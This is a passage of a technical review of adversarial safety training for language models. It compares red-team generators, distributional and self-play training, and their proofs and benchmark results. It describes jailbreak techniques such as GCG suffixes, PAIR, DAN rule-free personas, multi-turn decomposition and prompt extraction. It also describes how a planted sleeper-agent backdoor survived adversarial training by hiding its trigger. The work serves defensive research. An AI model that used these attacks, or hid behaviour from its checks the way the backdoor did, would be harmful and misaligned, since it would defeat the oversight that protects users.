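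The earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues on Gemma-2b-it found a similar asymmetry between their two-stage GFlowNet attacker and the other reinforcement learning attackers. But the three papers aren't independent. Minsu Kim and Yoshua Bengio worked on both that experiment and *Active Attacks*, and Kwon and colleagues used the earlier GFlowNet code and followed much of the *Active Attacks* set-up. Each team also found that its own attacker was the best, and part of that advantage may come from tuning, since a team knows its own method well and can spend more effort on its settings. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare S-GFN with *Active Attacks*.

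### Other explanations

Yun and colleagues have some evidence that the small size of the targets doesn't matter, although a model with 1.5 billion weights may depend more on superficial cues than a larger one. They fine-tuned larger models on prompts that attackers had found on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Averaged over the attackers in the test, Llama-3.3-70B then blocked 66.6% of prompts after training on REINFORCE's prompts, 70.5% after training on GFlowNet's and 99.3% after training on those from Active Attacks. Training on prompts from a model that had only seen five examples of attacks gave 71.8%, so the REINFORCE prompts were no better than prompts that had mostly failed on the Qwen model. But nobody had searched for the 70-billion-weight model's own worst prompts, so this tests only indirectly how overfitting changes with size.

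A single fixed refusal could also encourage shortcuts, because the model never has to mention what the request was about. Kwon and colleagues describe using a stock refusal in the main text of their paper, but write in the appendix that another model generated the refusals. In *Active Attacks*, the target model wrote a refusal for each prompt, and the gap between generators still appeared. Overfitting can therefore happen without a fixed refusal, though a fixed refusal might make it worse.

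It is harder to rule out that the fine-tuned models learned to satisfy one particular judge. Kwon and colleagues rescored attacks on the original model with a different classifier, ShieldGemma. GFN's success rate barely changed, at 91.4%, and S-GFN's was 93.6%, so these two attackers weren't just exploiting the first judge. But Kwon and colleagues don't report the same check for the fine-tuned models.

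Some of the "attacks" were also harmless. One example in *Active Attacks* is a question about the best treatment for tetanus, which the judge had put in the "specialised advice" category. A model that learns to refuse such questions will score better on the paper's tests but be less useful. Neither paper measured over-refusal directly. Both teams checked general ability with tests such as MMLU and found almost no change, but Xhonneux and colleagues had already shown that a model can score well on such tests and still refuse ordinary requests. The nearly perfect results after training on S-GFN or Active Attacks prompts could therefore be partly due to over-refusal.

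Some evidence also suggests that overfitting isn't inevitable. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The table shows average results for versions trained on different kinds of harmful prompts.

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
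| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

The version trained without any jailbreaks did about as well as the one trained on all three kinds. One possible reason is that the method changes the model less, which leaves less room for learning a shortcut. However, the developers tested their own defence, and an average over attacks can hide a bad result on one of them. Results can be uneven across attacks, as with R2D2, which resisted GCG far better than it resisted PAIR.

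### How to tell the explanations apart

A cleaner experiment would start with several generators that succeed about equally often against the same model. The researcher would remove near-duplicate prompts, then take the same number of successful ones from each generator. Every version of the model would get the same refusals, harmless data and number of training steps. The researcher would then change one thing at a time.

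| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variety | Draw 500 prompts from 3, 30 or 300 kinds of attack | Held-out success falls as the number of kinds rises |
| Too little data | Use 50, 500 or 5,000 prompts from the same 30 kinds | Held-out success falls as the number of prompts rises |
| Similar generators | Test with generators built on unrelated models and methods | Protection drops sharply on the unrelated ones |
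| A small target | Repeat the search and the training on larger models | The gap between generators shrinks with size |
| A fixed refusal | Use written refusals for half of the models | The gap shrinks with written refusals |
| The judge | Regrade the responses with a second judge and human readers | The gap shrinks when the grader changes |

All of these tests also need new prompts from the training generator, to distinguish overfitting to the generator from memorising specific prompts. They also need harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, so the researcher can compare models at similar refusal rates. Ideally, somebody with no stake in any of the generators would run the experiment.

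*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies part of this design to a related problem, detecting prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. It trains a detector on three of four attack families and tests it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. This is probably an easier problem than recognising every kind of harmful request, because the attacks all have the same goal. But a developer could also leave out each generator in turn during safety fine-tuning.

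### A planted trigger that red teaming missed

In the extreme case, the failure depends on something the generator almost never writes. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere created such a case on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, a kind of hidden behaviour called a *backdoor*. They then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

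For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave without the trigger and trained it to respond safely to them. This removed the failures that red teaming had found, but the trigger still made the model misbehave. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better and gave a false impression of safety.

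The result makes sense given the training data. The rules "never misbehave" and "misbehave only when the exact trigger is present" give the same responses to every prompt that lacks the trigger, so if red teaming never produces the trigger, both rules have the same training loss. The second rule also requires a smaller change to a model that already has a backdoor. The same reasoning applies to a model that learns to refuse poems, except that with a backdoor, more varied prompts help only if they happen to include the trigger.

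The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive adversarial training, but not that ordinary training creates backdoors. The researchers deliberately taught the behaviour and chose a trigger that the search was unlikely to find. Ordinary jailbreaks are different because nobody designed the weakness to stay hidden. The result is more relevant to cases where someone tampers with the training data, or to the deceptive models that worried Hubinger in 2019.

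Later work has made some progress on removing backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues weakened backdoors with unknown triggers by perturbing the models' activations during preference training, and found no clear harm to normal behaviour. Preference training without the perturbations had little or no effect on the backdoors in most cases, even when they added approximate guesses at the trigger to the prompts. The perturbations can work without reproducing the trigger, as long as they can put the model into a similar internal state.

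Even defenders who know a backdoor's trigger may fail to remove the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that inputs quite different from the original trigger can activate the same backdoor, and that defences which neutralise that trigger often leave these alternatives working. They recommend targeting the backdoor's direction in the model's internal representations instead of any particular trigger.

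## Does covering a wider range of prompts help?

Covering a wider range of prompts probably helps, but the most prominent evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *Distributional adversarial training* uses varied prompts generated by a diffusion language model. When it was used on one model, at least one tested attack succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 77% for the next best method. But that lead comes from a single attack, which generates its prompts the same way as the training data. Against the other attacks, the method does no better than its strongest alternative.

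### Search error and coverage error

Hu and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that adversarial training can fall short in two ways. The search may miss the worst input near a training prompt, or the training prompts may leave out whole kinds of wording that people use. The total shortfall is

R_all − R_found = (R_all − R_train) + (R_train − R_found).

R_all is the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that lead to harmful responses in natural language. R_train is the same average over only the training prompts, and R_found is the average loss that the search reached. The *coverage error* is R_all − R_train, and the *search error* is R_train − R_found. If the three averages were 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the total shortfall would be 1.1, and a perfect search would remove only 0.4 of it.

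Most methods try to reduce the search error. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), for example, perturbs the embeddings of a fixed list of requests, so a longer search explores the same neighbourhoods more thoroughly. Refusals can fail well outside those neighbourhoods, on simple rewordings with no optimised text, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024).

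A developer who knows about a gap can close it easily. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of reworded requests. Before this training, the rewording succeeded on 74% of requests when given 20 attempts at each. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, it succeeded on 24%, and the model refused 6% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. When refusals made up 5%, the rewording never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. Developers also can't list every rewording in advance, so Hu and colleagues use a model to generate rewordings.

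### Working backwards from the response

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce a response to a prompt but not a prompt for a given response. A *diffusion language model* starts with a text in which every token is hidden and fills in the tokens over several steps, in any order. It can therefore hold a response fixed and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, introduced this as an attack. Three of them also worked on distributional adversarial training, which runs as follows:

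1. Take a harmful response from the training portion of HarmBench.
2. Have a diffusion model called LLaDA write 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
3. Try the prompts on the target model and keep the 16 that a judge scores as most harmful. Over 100 harmful behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts.
4. Perturb the embeddings of each prompt and update the weights, as in CAT, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

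If y is the harmful response, r the refusal and δ the perturbation, the objective is

min_θ E_y E_(x∼p(x|y)) [ max_δ ( ln p_θ(y | x + δ) − ln p_θ(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL.

Here p(x | y) is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for the response y. Sampling from it is meant to reduce the coverage error, and the search for δ is meant to reduce the search error. Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of δ and relied on the limited number of search steps to keep it small. If the search were unlimited, the starting prompt would hardly matter, because the search could turn it into any other prompt of the same length.

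The diffusion model doesn't use the target model's weights, so its prompts should exploit patterns in ordinary text that many models have learned. Prompts that broke Llama3-8B did transfer to five other models much more often than GCG suffixes did. They were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.178 on a measure where identical texts score 1.

### The 2Mε bound

Hu and colleagues prove that training on diffusion prompts is nearly as good as training on real ones if the two distributions are close. Let q(x | y) be the true distribution of prompts that lead to y, and let ℓ(x) be the worst-case loss near prompt x. Assume that ℓ(x) always lies between −M and M. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

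TV = ½ Σₓ |q(x | y) − p(x | y)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. For a given response, the average losses under the two distributions differ by

|Σₓ ℓ(x) · (q(x | y) − p(x | y))| ≤ M · Σₓ |q(x | y) − p(x | y)| = 2M · TV.

If the distance, averaged over harmful responses, is at most ε, then

|R_all − R_diffusion| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_diffusion is the average worst-case loss on diffusion prompts. With M = 10 and ε = 0.05, for example, the average loss on real prompts can be at most 1 higher than on diffusion prompts.

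But both averages lie between −M and M, so they can't differ by more than 2M, whatever ε is. The bound is only informative if ε is well below 1, and nobody knows whether it is. To measure ε, a researcher would need the true probability of every prompt that could lead to a given harmful response, and collections of text contain few examples for any one response. Small errors also add up over a whole prompt. Suppose each token were an independent choice between two equally likely options, and the diffusion model gave them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The distance would be 0.1 for one token but about 0.58 for a prompt of 64 tokens.

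Lüdke and colleagues make a similar assumption and have some indirect evidence for it. They compared three diffusion models and found that those trained on more text produced better attacks on models that developers had hardened. This result fits the idea that more training brings a diffusion model closer to the true distribution, but it doesn't give a value for ε.

The filter in step 3 is a more serious problem for the theorem. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts roughly restricts the distribution to 1.6% of its probability, which moves it by a total variation distance of 1 − 0.016 = 0.984. So even with a perfect diffusion model, the bound for the prompts used in training would be about 1.97M, barely below the 2M that holds automatically. M could also be very large, because the loss on a refusal has no upper limit. Hu and colleagues suggest capping the loss to satisfy the theorem, but they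 removed CAT's cut-offs in training because the models were more robust without them.

### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. They counted a request as broken if at least one response scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT, a judge that grades harmfulness from 0 to 1. In the table, "random variation" means 1,000 copies of each request with scrambled words, letters and capitals, and "plain" means 1,000 attempts with the original wording. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

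| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Plain | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B** | | | | | | | |
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
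| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | | | | | |
| Original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Distributional | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On both models, distributional training has by far the lowest rate in the "any attack" column. It made Llama3-8B refuse many more harmless prompts, with the share answered falling from 66.0% to 46.4%, but CAT had exactly the same cost. (The XSTest figures aren't comparable with those from MixAT's own tests.)

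The "any attack" column depends almost entirely on the diffusion attack. For CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT on Llama3-8B, the "any attack" and diffusion columns are identical, so the other four attacks broke no request that the diffusion attack didn't also break.

The table doesn't list a combined rate for those four attacks, but that rate must lie between the highest of the four rates and their sum. On Llama3-8B, the range is 4% to 10% for MixAT, 8% to 18% for distributional training, and 13% to 17% for CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, it is 5% to 7% for MixAT, 5% to 8% for distributional training, and 14% to 34% for CAT. Without the diffusion attack, MixAT therefore does about as well as distributional training, and possibly better.

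The comparison with CAT is more encouraging. The PAIR attack succeeded on 14 requests against the CAT version of Qwen2.5-14B and on none against the distributional version. Neither method trained on PAIR's prompts. Some of this gain may have come from a better search, since distributional training used 40 search steps per prompt and CAT used 20. The distributional version also refused more harmless prompts.

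### The same generator in training and testing

The diffusion attack uses new requests, but it writes its prompts with the same method that produced the training data. The only diffusion model the paper lists is the one that generated the training prompts. A low success rate for this attack may therefore mean that the trained model has learned to handle natural language in general, or that it has learned to recognise text from one generator.

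Results from the version trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations suggest that the second effect is real. Before training, the diffusion attack succeeded on 98% of requests and random variation on 99%. Afterwards, the diffusion attack succeeded on 23%, but random variation still succeeded on 88%. This is overfitting to the generator by the usual definition. Allowing many attempts doesn't fully explain the difference. If all requests were equally hard, these figures would mean that the success rate per attempt fell about 15-fold for diffusion prompts and only about twofold for random variation.

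Adding the perturbations reduced the success rate of random variation to zero, so the full method doesn't have this weakness. But CAT also reduced it to zero without any diffusion prompts. The perturbations seem to protect against random variation, and the diffusion prompts seem to protect against the diffusion attack. The main evidence that diffusion prompts help against other attacks is therefore the result on PAIR.

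Two other experiments on Llama3-8B used the diffusion attack. In the first, Hu and colleagues increased the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from one to 16, and the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. (The main table gives 32% for 16 prompts. The models in this experiment answered only about 40% of XSTest, which may explain the difference.) Hu and colleagues present this result as support for their theorem, but ε depends on the quality of the diffusion model, which drawing more prompts doesn't change. The result does show that training on more prompts from a generator improves resistance to that generator.

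The second experiment compared the 16 best prompts out of 1,000 with the 16 worst. The model resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of requests after training on the best, and on 39% after training on the worst. Training on just one good prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful requests. But they ranked the prompts by how likely the target model was to respond harmfully, and a successful GCG suffix would also rank highly. A simpler explanation is that the worst prompts hardly worked even on the original model, so training on them had little effect.

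### Evidence from other attacks

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested distributional training on seven attacks that don't use diffusion. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score across these attacks, from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The figures in brackets are the percentage of prompts refused in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

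| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | Distributional | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 (5.6) | 10.2 (21.5) | 8.7 (15.4) | 4.1 (12.5) |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 (10.0) | 6.6 (38.4) | 6.3 (27.4) | 4.2 (19.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 (1.2) | 12.7 (4.7) | 10.9 (3.3) | 5.3 (4.2) |

Distributional training beat latent adversarial training by 0.3 to 1.8 points, a far smaller lead than on the diffusion attack. It also led to fewer needless refusals, which may be the more useful result. It did little against requests hidden in computer code, lowering scores from 22–26 on the original models to 19–21. Chen and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for distributional training.

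Their method tries to cover a wider range of harmful behaviour inside the model, without generating any prompts. It adds a set of directions to the activations in an early layer and measures how each one shifts the activations in a later layer. If c₁, …, c_K are the average shifts and C is the matrix with these as its columns, the search maximises the *nuclear norm* of C, the sum of its singular values. This satisfies

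‖C‖_* ≤ ‖c₁‖ + … + ‖c_K‖,

with equality only if the shifts are all at right angles to each other. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. The search therefore favours shifts that are both large and different from each other. Some of the directions it found led to role-play or code, and the trained models scored only 6 to 9 on requests hidden in code.

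Chen and colleagues also found that the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as the full set of 512, and concluded that variety matters more than number. But they didn't test 64 similar or randomly chosen directions, so any 64 might have been enough.

Other evidence also suggests that wider coverage helps, but doesn't isolate its effect. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that, with adversarially chosen perturbations, Llama-3-8B became more robust as the perturbations covered more of the activations that real jailbreaks produce. With non-adversarial perturbations, coverage stayed low and robustness levelled off. But stronger perturbations could increase both coverage and robustness without the coverage causing the robustness.

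Markasserithodi and colleagues compared two sources of training prompts more directly. They used the same procedure to train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on rewrites from their own attacker and another on prompts from PAIR. Over five attacks, the average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2% for the first copy and 28.6% for the second. The copy trained on PAIR's prompts resisted PAIR well, but did much worse than the other copy against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. This is good evidence that the source of the prompts matters, but weaker evidence that variety helps, because Markasserithodi and colleagues didn't report how varied either set was or check that the two sets worked equally well on the original model.

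Their better copy also had a gap in its coverage. It refused 77% of JailbreakBench requests translated into languages such as Zulu, down from 92% before training. Its average score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores are low, and on a second set of requests the same attack worked slightly less well than before training. But training on a successful set of rewrites can evidently weaken refusals of other kinds of prompts.

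### What a fully held-out test would need

A fair test of distributional training would report the diffusion attack separately and base the main result on attacks unrelated to the training generator, including translations and simple rewordings. Hu and colleagues cite both as failures their method should fix, but none of their five attacks specifically tests either. People who haven't seen the training prompts should also try to break the model.

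The researcher would also need a second copy of the model, trained in the same way on 1,600 equally successful prompts from another source, such as rewrites by an ordinary language model. If the copy trained on diffusion prompts did better on attacks unrelated to either source, that would be good evidence for wider coverage. If each copy did better only against its own generator, training on diffusion prompts would just have made the model overfit to a different generator.

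The judge should also be new, because Hu and colleagues used versions of StrongREJECT both to choose the training prompts and to grade the finished models. Finally, the test should include a diffusion attacker tuned against the finished model. Lüdke and colleagues point to later work in which researchers trained a diffusion model to write more harmful prompts, so resistance to the untuned attacker may not hold against tuned ones.

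## Does an attacker that keeps learning help?

An attacker that keeps learning is clearly useful for testing, and it probably makes training somewhat more effective. In one experiment, a set of jailbreaks initially succeeded 69.6% of the time. Training the model on requests rewritten by an attacker that never improved cut that rate to 16.6%, and letting the attacker learn during training cut it to 8.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on rewritten requests rather than from the attacker's learning.

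Developers can organise the training in three ways. With static attack data, they collect prompts once and train the target model on them. With rounds of attack and repair, an attacker model writes a large batch of prompts against a frozen target, then the developers update both models and repeat. With simultaneous training, they update both models after every small batch, so the attacker always trains against a nearly up-to-date version of the target.

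### Rounds of attack and repair

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. One copy became the target. Another became the attacker, after learning from about 1,700 handwritten adversarial prompts to turn one such prompt into a similar one. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker writes new prompts modelled on the previous round's successes.
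2. The target responds, and two reward models score the responses for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe responses.
4. The target trains on those of its own responses that scored well on both measures.

The helpfulness score keeps out curt refusals. One refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it didn't qualify.

Step 4 fits awkwardly with training on worst-case prompts. In the middle rounds, the target gave one response per prompt, so it trained only on prompts it had just handled safely. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this by adding a safety instruction to the prompts in the first round and sampling several responses per prompt in the last round.

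The table shows the percentage of responses that the safety reward model marked as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's collection | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

In Ge and colleagues' experiments, the attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. They stopped after the fourth round because the attacker no longer found enough failures to train on. They also tested an attacker that only imitated examples, without updating its weights, and it drew the fewest unsafe responses and improved the target least.

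Human raters saw a smaller improvement. On the handwritten prompts, the share of responses they marked as unsafe fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of about 54%, compared with 85% according to the reward model. The target may have learned to score well with the reward model that chose its training data. But the reward model also flagged only about half as many unsafe responses as people did from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which hadn't trained on its scores, so it may instead be missing many of the failures that fairly safe models still make.

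*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made better use of failures by including them in preference training. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, and the target gave five responses to each prompt, for a total of 125,000 responses. The target was then trained to favour a safe response over an unsafe one to the same prompt, and the attacker to favour a prompt that had worked over one that hadn't. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate on the paper's test prompts had fallen from 62.2% to 7.0%, compared with 5.5% for Meta's own chat version of the model.

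They also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

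The original attacker's success rate fell to 3.1%, while the newest attacker still succeeded 74.0% of the time. A developer who kept testing with the original attacker might have thought the work was nearly finished. This is strong evidence for updating the attacker used in tests, but it doesn't show how much the updates helped the target.

Diao and colleagues also trained the original target on the attack data from all three rounds at once. That target failed on 26.8% of their test prompts, compared with 7.0% for the target trained in stages. Training in stages evidently helped, but both targets were trained on the same attacks, so the comparison can't show whether the later attacks were more useful than the earlier ones.

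### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. Their method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both roles under different instructions.

Training starts from 26,000 plain requests in the WildJailbreak collection, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, trying to disguise harmful requests without changing their purpose and to make harmless ones look like attacks. The rest go to the defender unchanged. The attacker and defender can each reason privately before answering. A judge called WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

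The defender gains or loses an amount *a* depending on whether its response is harmless, and an amount *b* depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer.

| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | a − b |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −a − b |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | a + b |
| Harmless | Refusal | a − b |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −a + b |

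The attacker receives the opposite amount. Both roles also earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns another if its rewrite keeps the seed's original label.

The harmless seeds are meant to discourage blanket refusal. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and half of the prompts are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that always decides correctly averages 2. A drawback, shown in the second row, is that safe partial help with a harmful request, which OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give, earns less than a refusal.

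To preserve ordinary conversation, Liu and colleagues also trained on 30,000 ordinary requests at the same time, with answers and reasoning from the original model. Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 36.9 to 21.0 without this data and rose to 38.1 with it.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simpler game. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal earns 0. Let V(A, D) be the average reward when attacker A plays defender D. The defender wants V to be high and the attacker wants it to be low. At a *Nash equilibrium* (A\*, D\*), neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof has three steps:

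1. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0, so V(A\*, D\*) ≥ 0.
2. Suppose D\* averaged less than 0 on some prompt x. The attacker could send only x and push V below 0, so A\* wouldn't be its best strategy.
3. D\* must therefore average at least 0 on every possible prompt, including prompts that A\* never writes.

The conclusion is attractive because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that the judge is correct. If the judge misses some kind of harmful response, the equilibrium defender can give that response and still get the full reward.

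Step 2 also needs an attacker that can send any prompt. The real attacker rewrites seeds and is trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model, so it will rarely write anything like a GCG suffix.

The theorem also requires training to reach an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that it will, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They stopped training after 200 steps. The theorem applies even less directly when the attacker and defender share weights, because an equilibrium is defined by what happens when one player changes alone, and every update to a shared model can change both.

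Even at equilibrium, the bound concerns average reward if the defender samples its responses. Suppose it responds unsafely to a prompt with probability u, and its safe responses earn s on average. The theorem requires

(1 − u)s − u ≥ 0, so u ≤ s/(1 + s).

If s is 1, up to half of the responses could be unsafe on prompts that the equilibrium attacker doesn't write. The theorem is attractive because it covers these prompts. This can't happen on prompts the attacker does write, because the defender could get a higher reward by replacing each unsafe response with a refusal. The stronger conclusion, that every response is safe, holds if the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt.

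The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. If *a* equals *b*, a harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless earns 0, the same as a refusal, so a reward of at least 0 no longer guarantees that the answer is safe.

Liu and colleagues suggest treating the format and rewriting bonuses as limits on the strategies each player may use, and claim that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the printed proof doesn't work under these limits, because it relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that sends one harmful prompt forever. The limits rule out both, since the defender can't refuse harmless requests and the attacker must be able to produce harmless prompts. Using a defender that refuses only harmful prompts might repair the proof.

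### Self-play compared with static data

The experiments offer better support than the theorem. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The attack columns show the percentage of jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful response. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | AlpacaEval score |
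|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Static | 51.4 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Static, with conversation data | 50.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with conversation data | 37.2 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

When both versions included conversation data, self-play beat static training by about 13 percentage points on WildJailbreak but did not beat it on DAN. On Llama-3.1-8B, the lead on WildJailbreak was 4.5 points (21.4% against 25.9%).

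Even the 13 points may have little to do with the attacker's learning. The static version seems to have trained only on plain requests, since Liu and colleagues took their training prompts from the plain part of WildJailbreak and kept the jailbreaks for testing. The self-play version also trained on rewritten requests, and on 50% more samples overall, so a large batch of rewrites from a fixed attacker might have worked just as well.

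The evidence is clearer that a changing defender makes the attacker more varied. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained through self-play, where the defender also learns. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each into 35 tactics. The first attacker used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed narrative, for 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Attackers that maximise reward tend to repeat themselves, and a tactic that works against a fixed defender keeps earning reward.

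They summarised the spread as an effective number of tactics,

2^H, where H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and p is the share of attacks that use each tactic. The result was 1.9 for the fixed defender and 4.6 for self-play. That is a real improvement, though still a small part of the 35 tactics on the list.

Self-play helped much less against attacks spread over a conversation. X-Teaming breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and asks them over several turns. After self-play, its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-weight model, and from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion-weight model. The test used 50 harmful requests, so the drop on the 7-billion-weight model is about four requests. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message per game. *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead trains the attacker on single messages first,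 then teaches it to escalate over several turns.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, latent adversarial training made the model more resistant to attacks, with DAN prompts succeeding 1.0% of the time compared with 21.3% for self-play. But it also reduced the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, while self-play raised it slightly, to 94.8%.

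A model that refuses nearly all such questions is useless, but latent training is sensitive to its settings, which may partly explain the refusals. The same latent version answered 82.4% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, and on Qwen2.5-7B the XSTest rate fell only to 0.552.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to Self-RedTeam's use of the same weights for attacker and defender. They argue that the two roles have conflicting goals, since a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. The conflict can also weaken the attacker. Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, found that their Llama attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, though their Qwen attackers almost never refused. They chose a shared model because training two would take more memory.

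The second objection is to making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's. The attacker could then win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' method, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The attacker and defender are separate models, and the judge compares two responses instead of scoring each alone.

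They also tested the effect of changing one part of the method at a time. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores each response alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
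| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fourth row is the control that the Self-RedTeam comparison lacked. Its attacker learned to produce rewrites in the right format but got no better at breaking the defender. Letting the attacker improve halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but lowered it by only 0.4 points on HarmBench.

The other two changes mattered more. AdvGame normally generates its training prompts and responses with a running average of each model's recent weights. Using the latest weights instead raised the WildJailbreak rate to 49.5%. A stable training procedure can therefore help the defender more than a learning attacker does.

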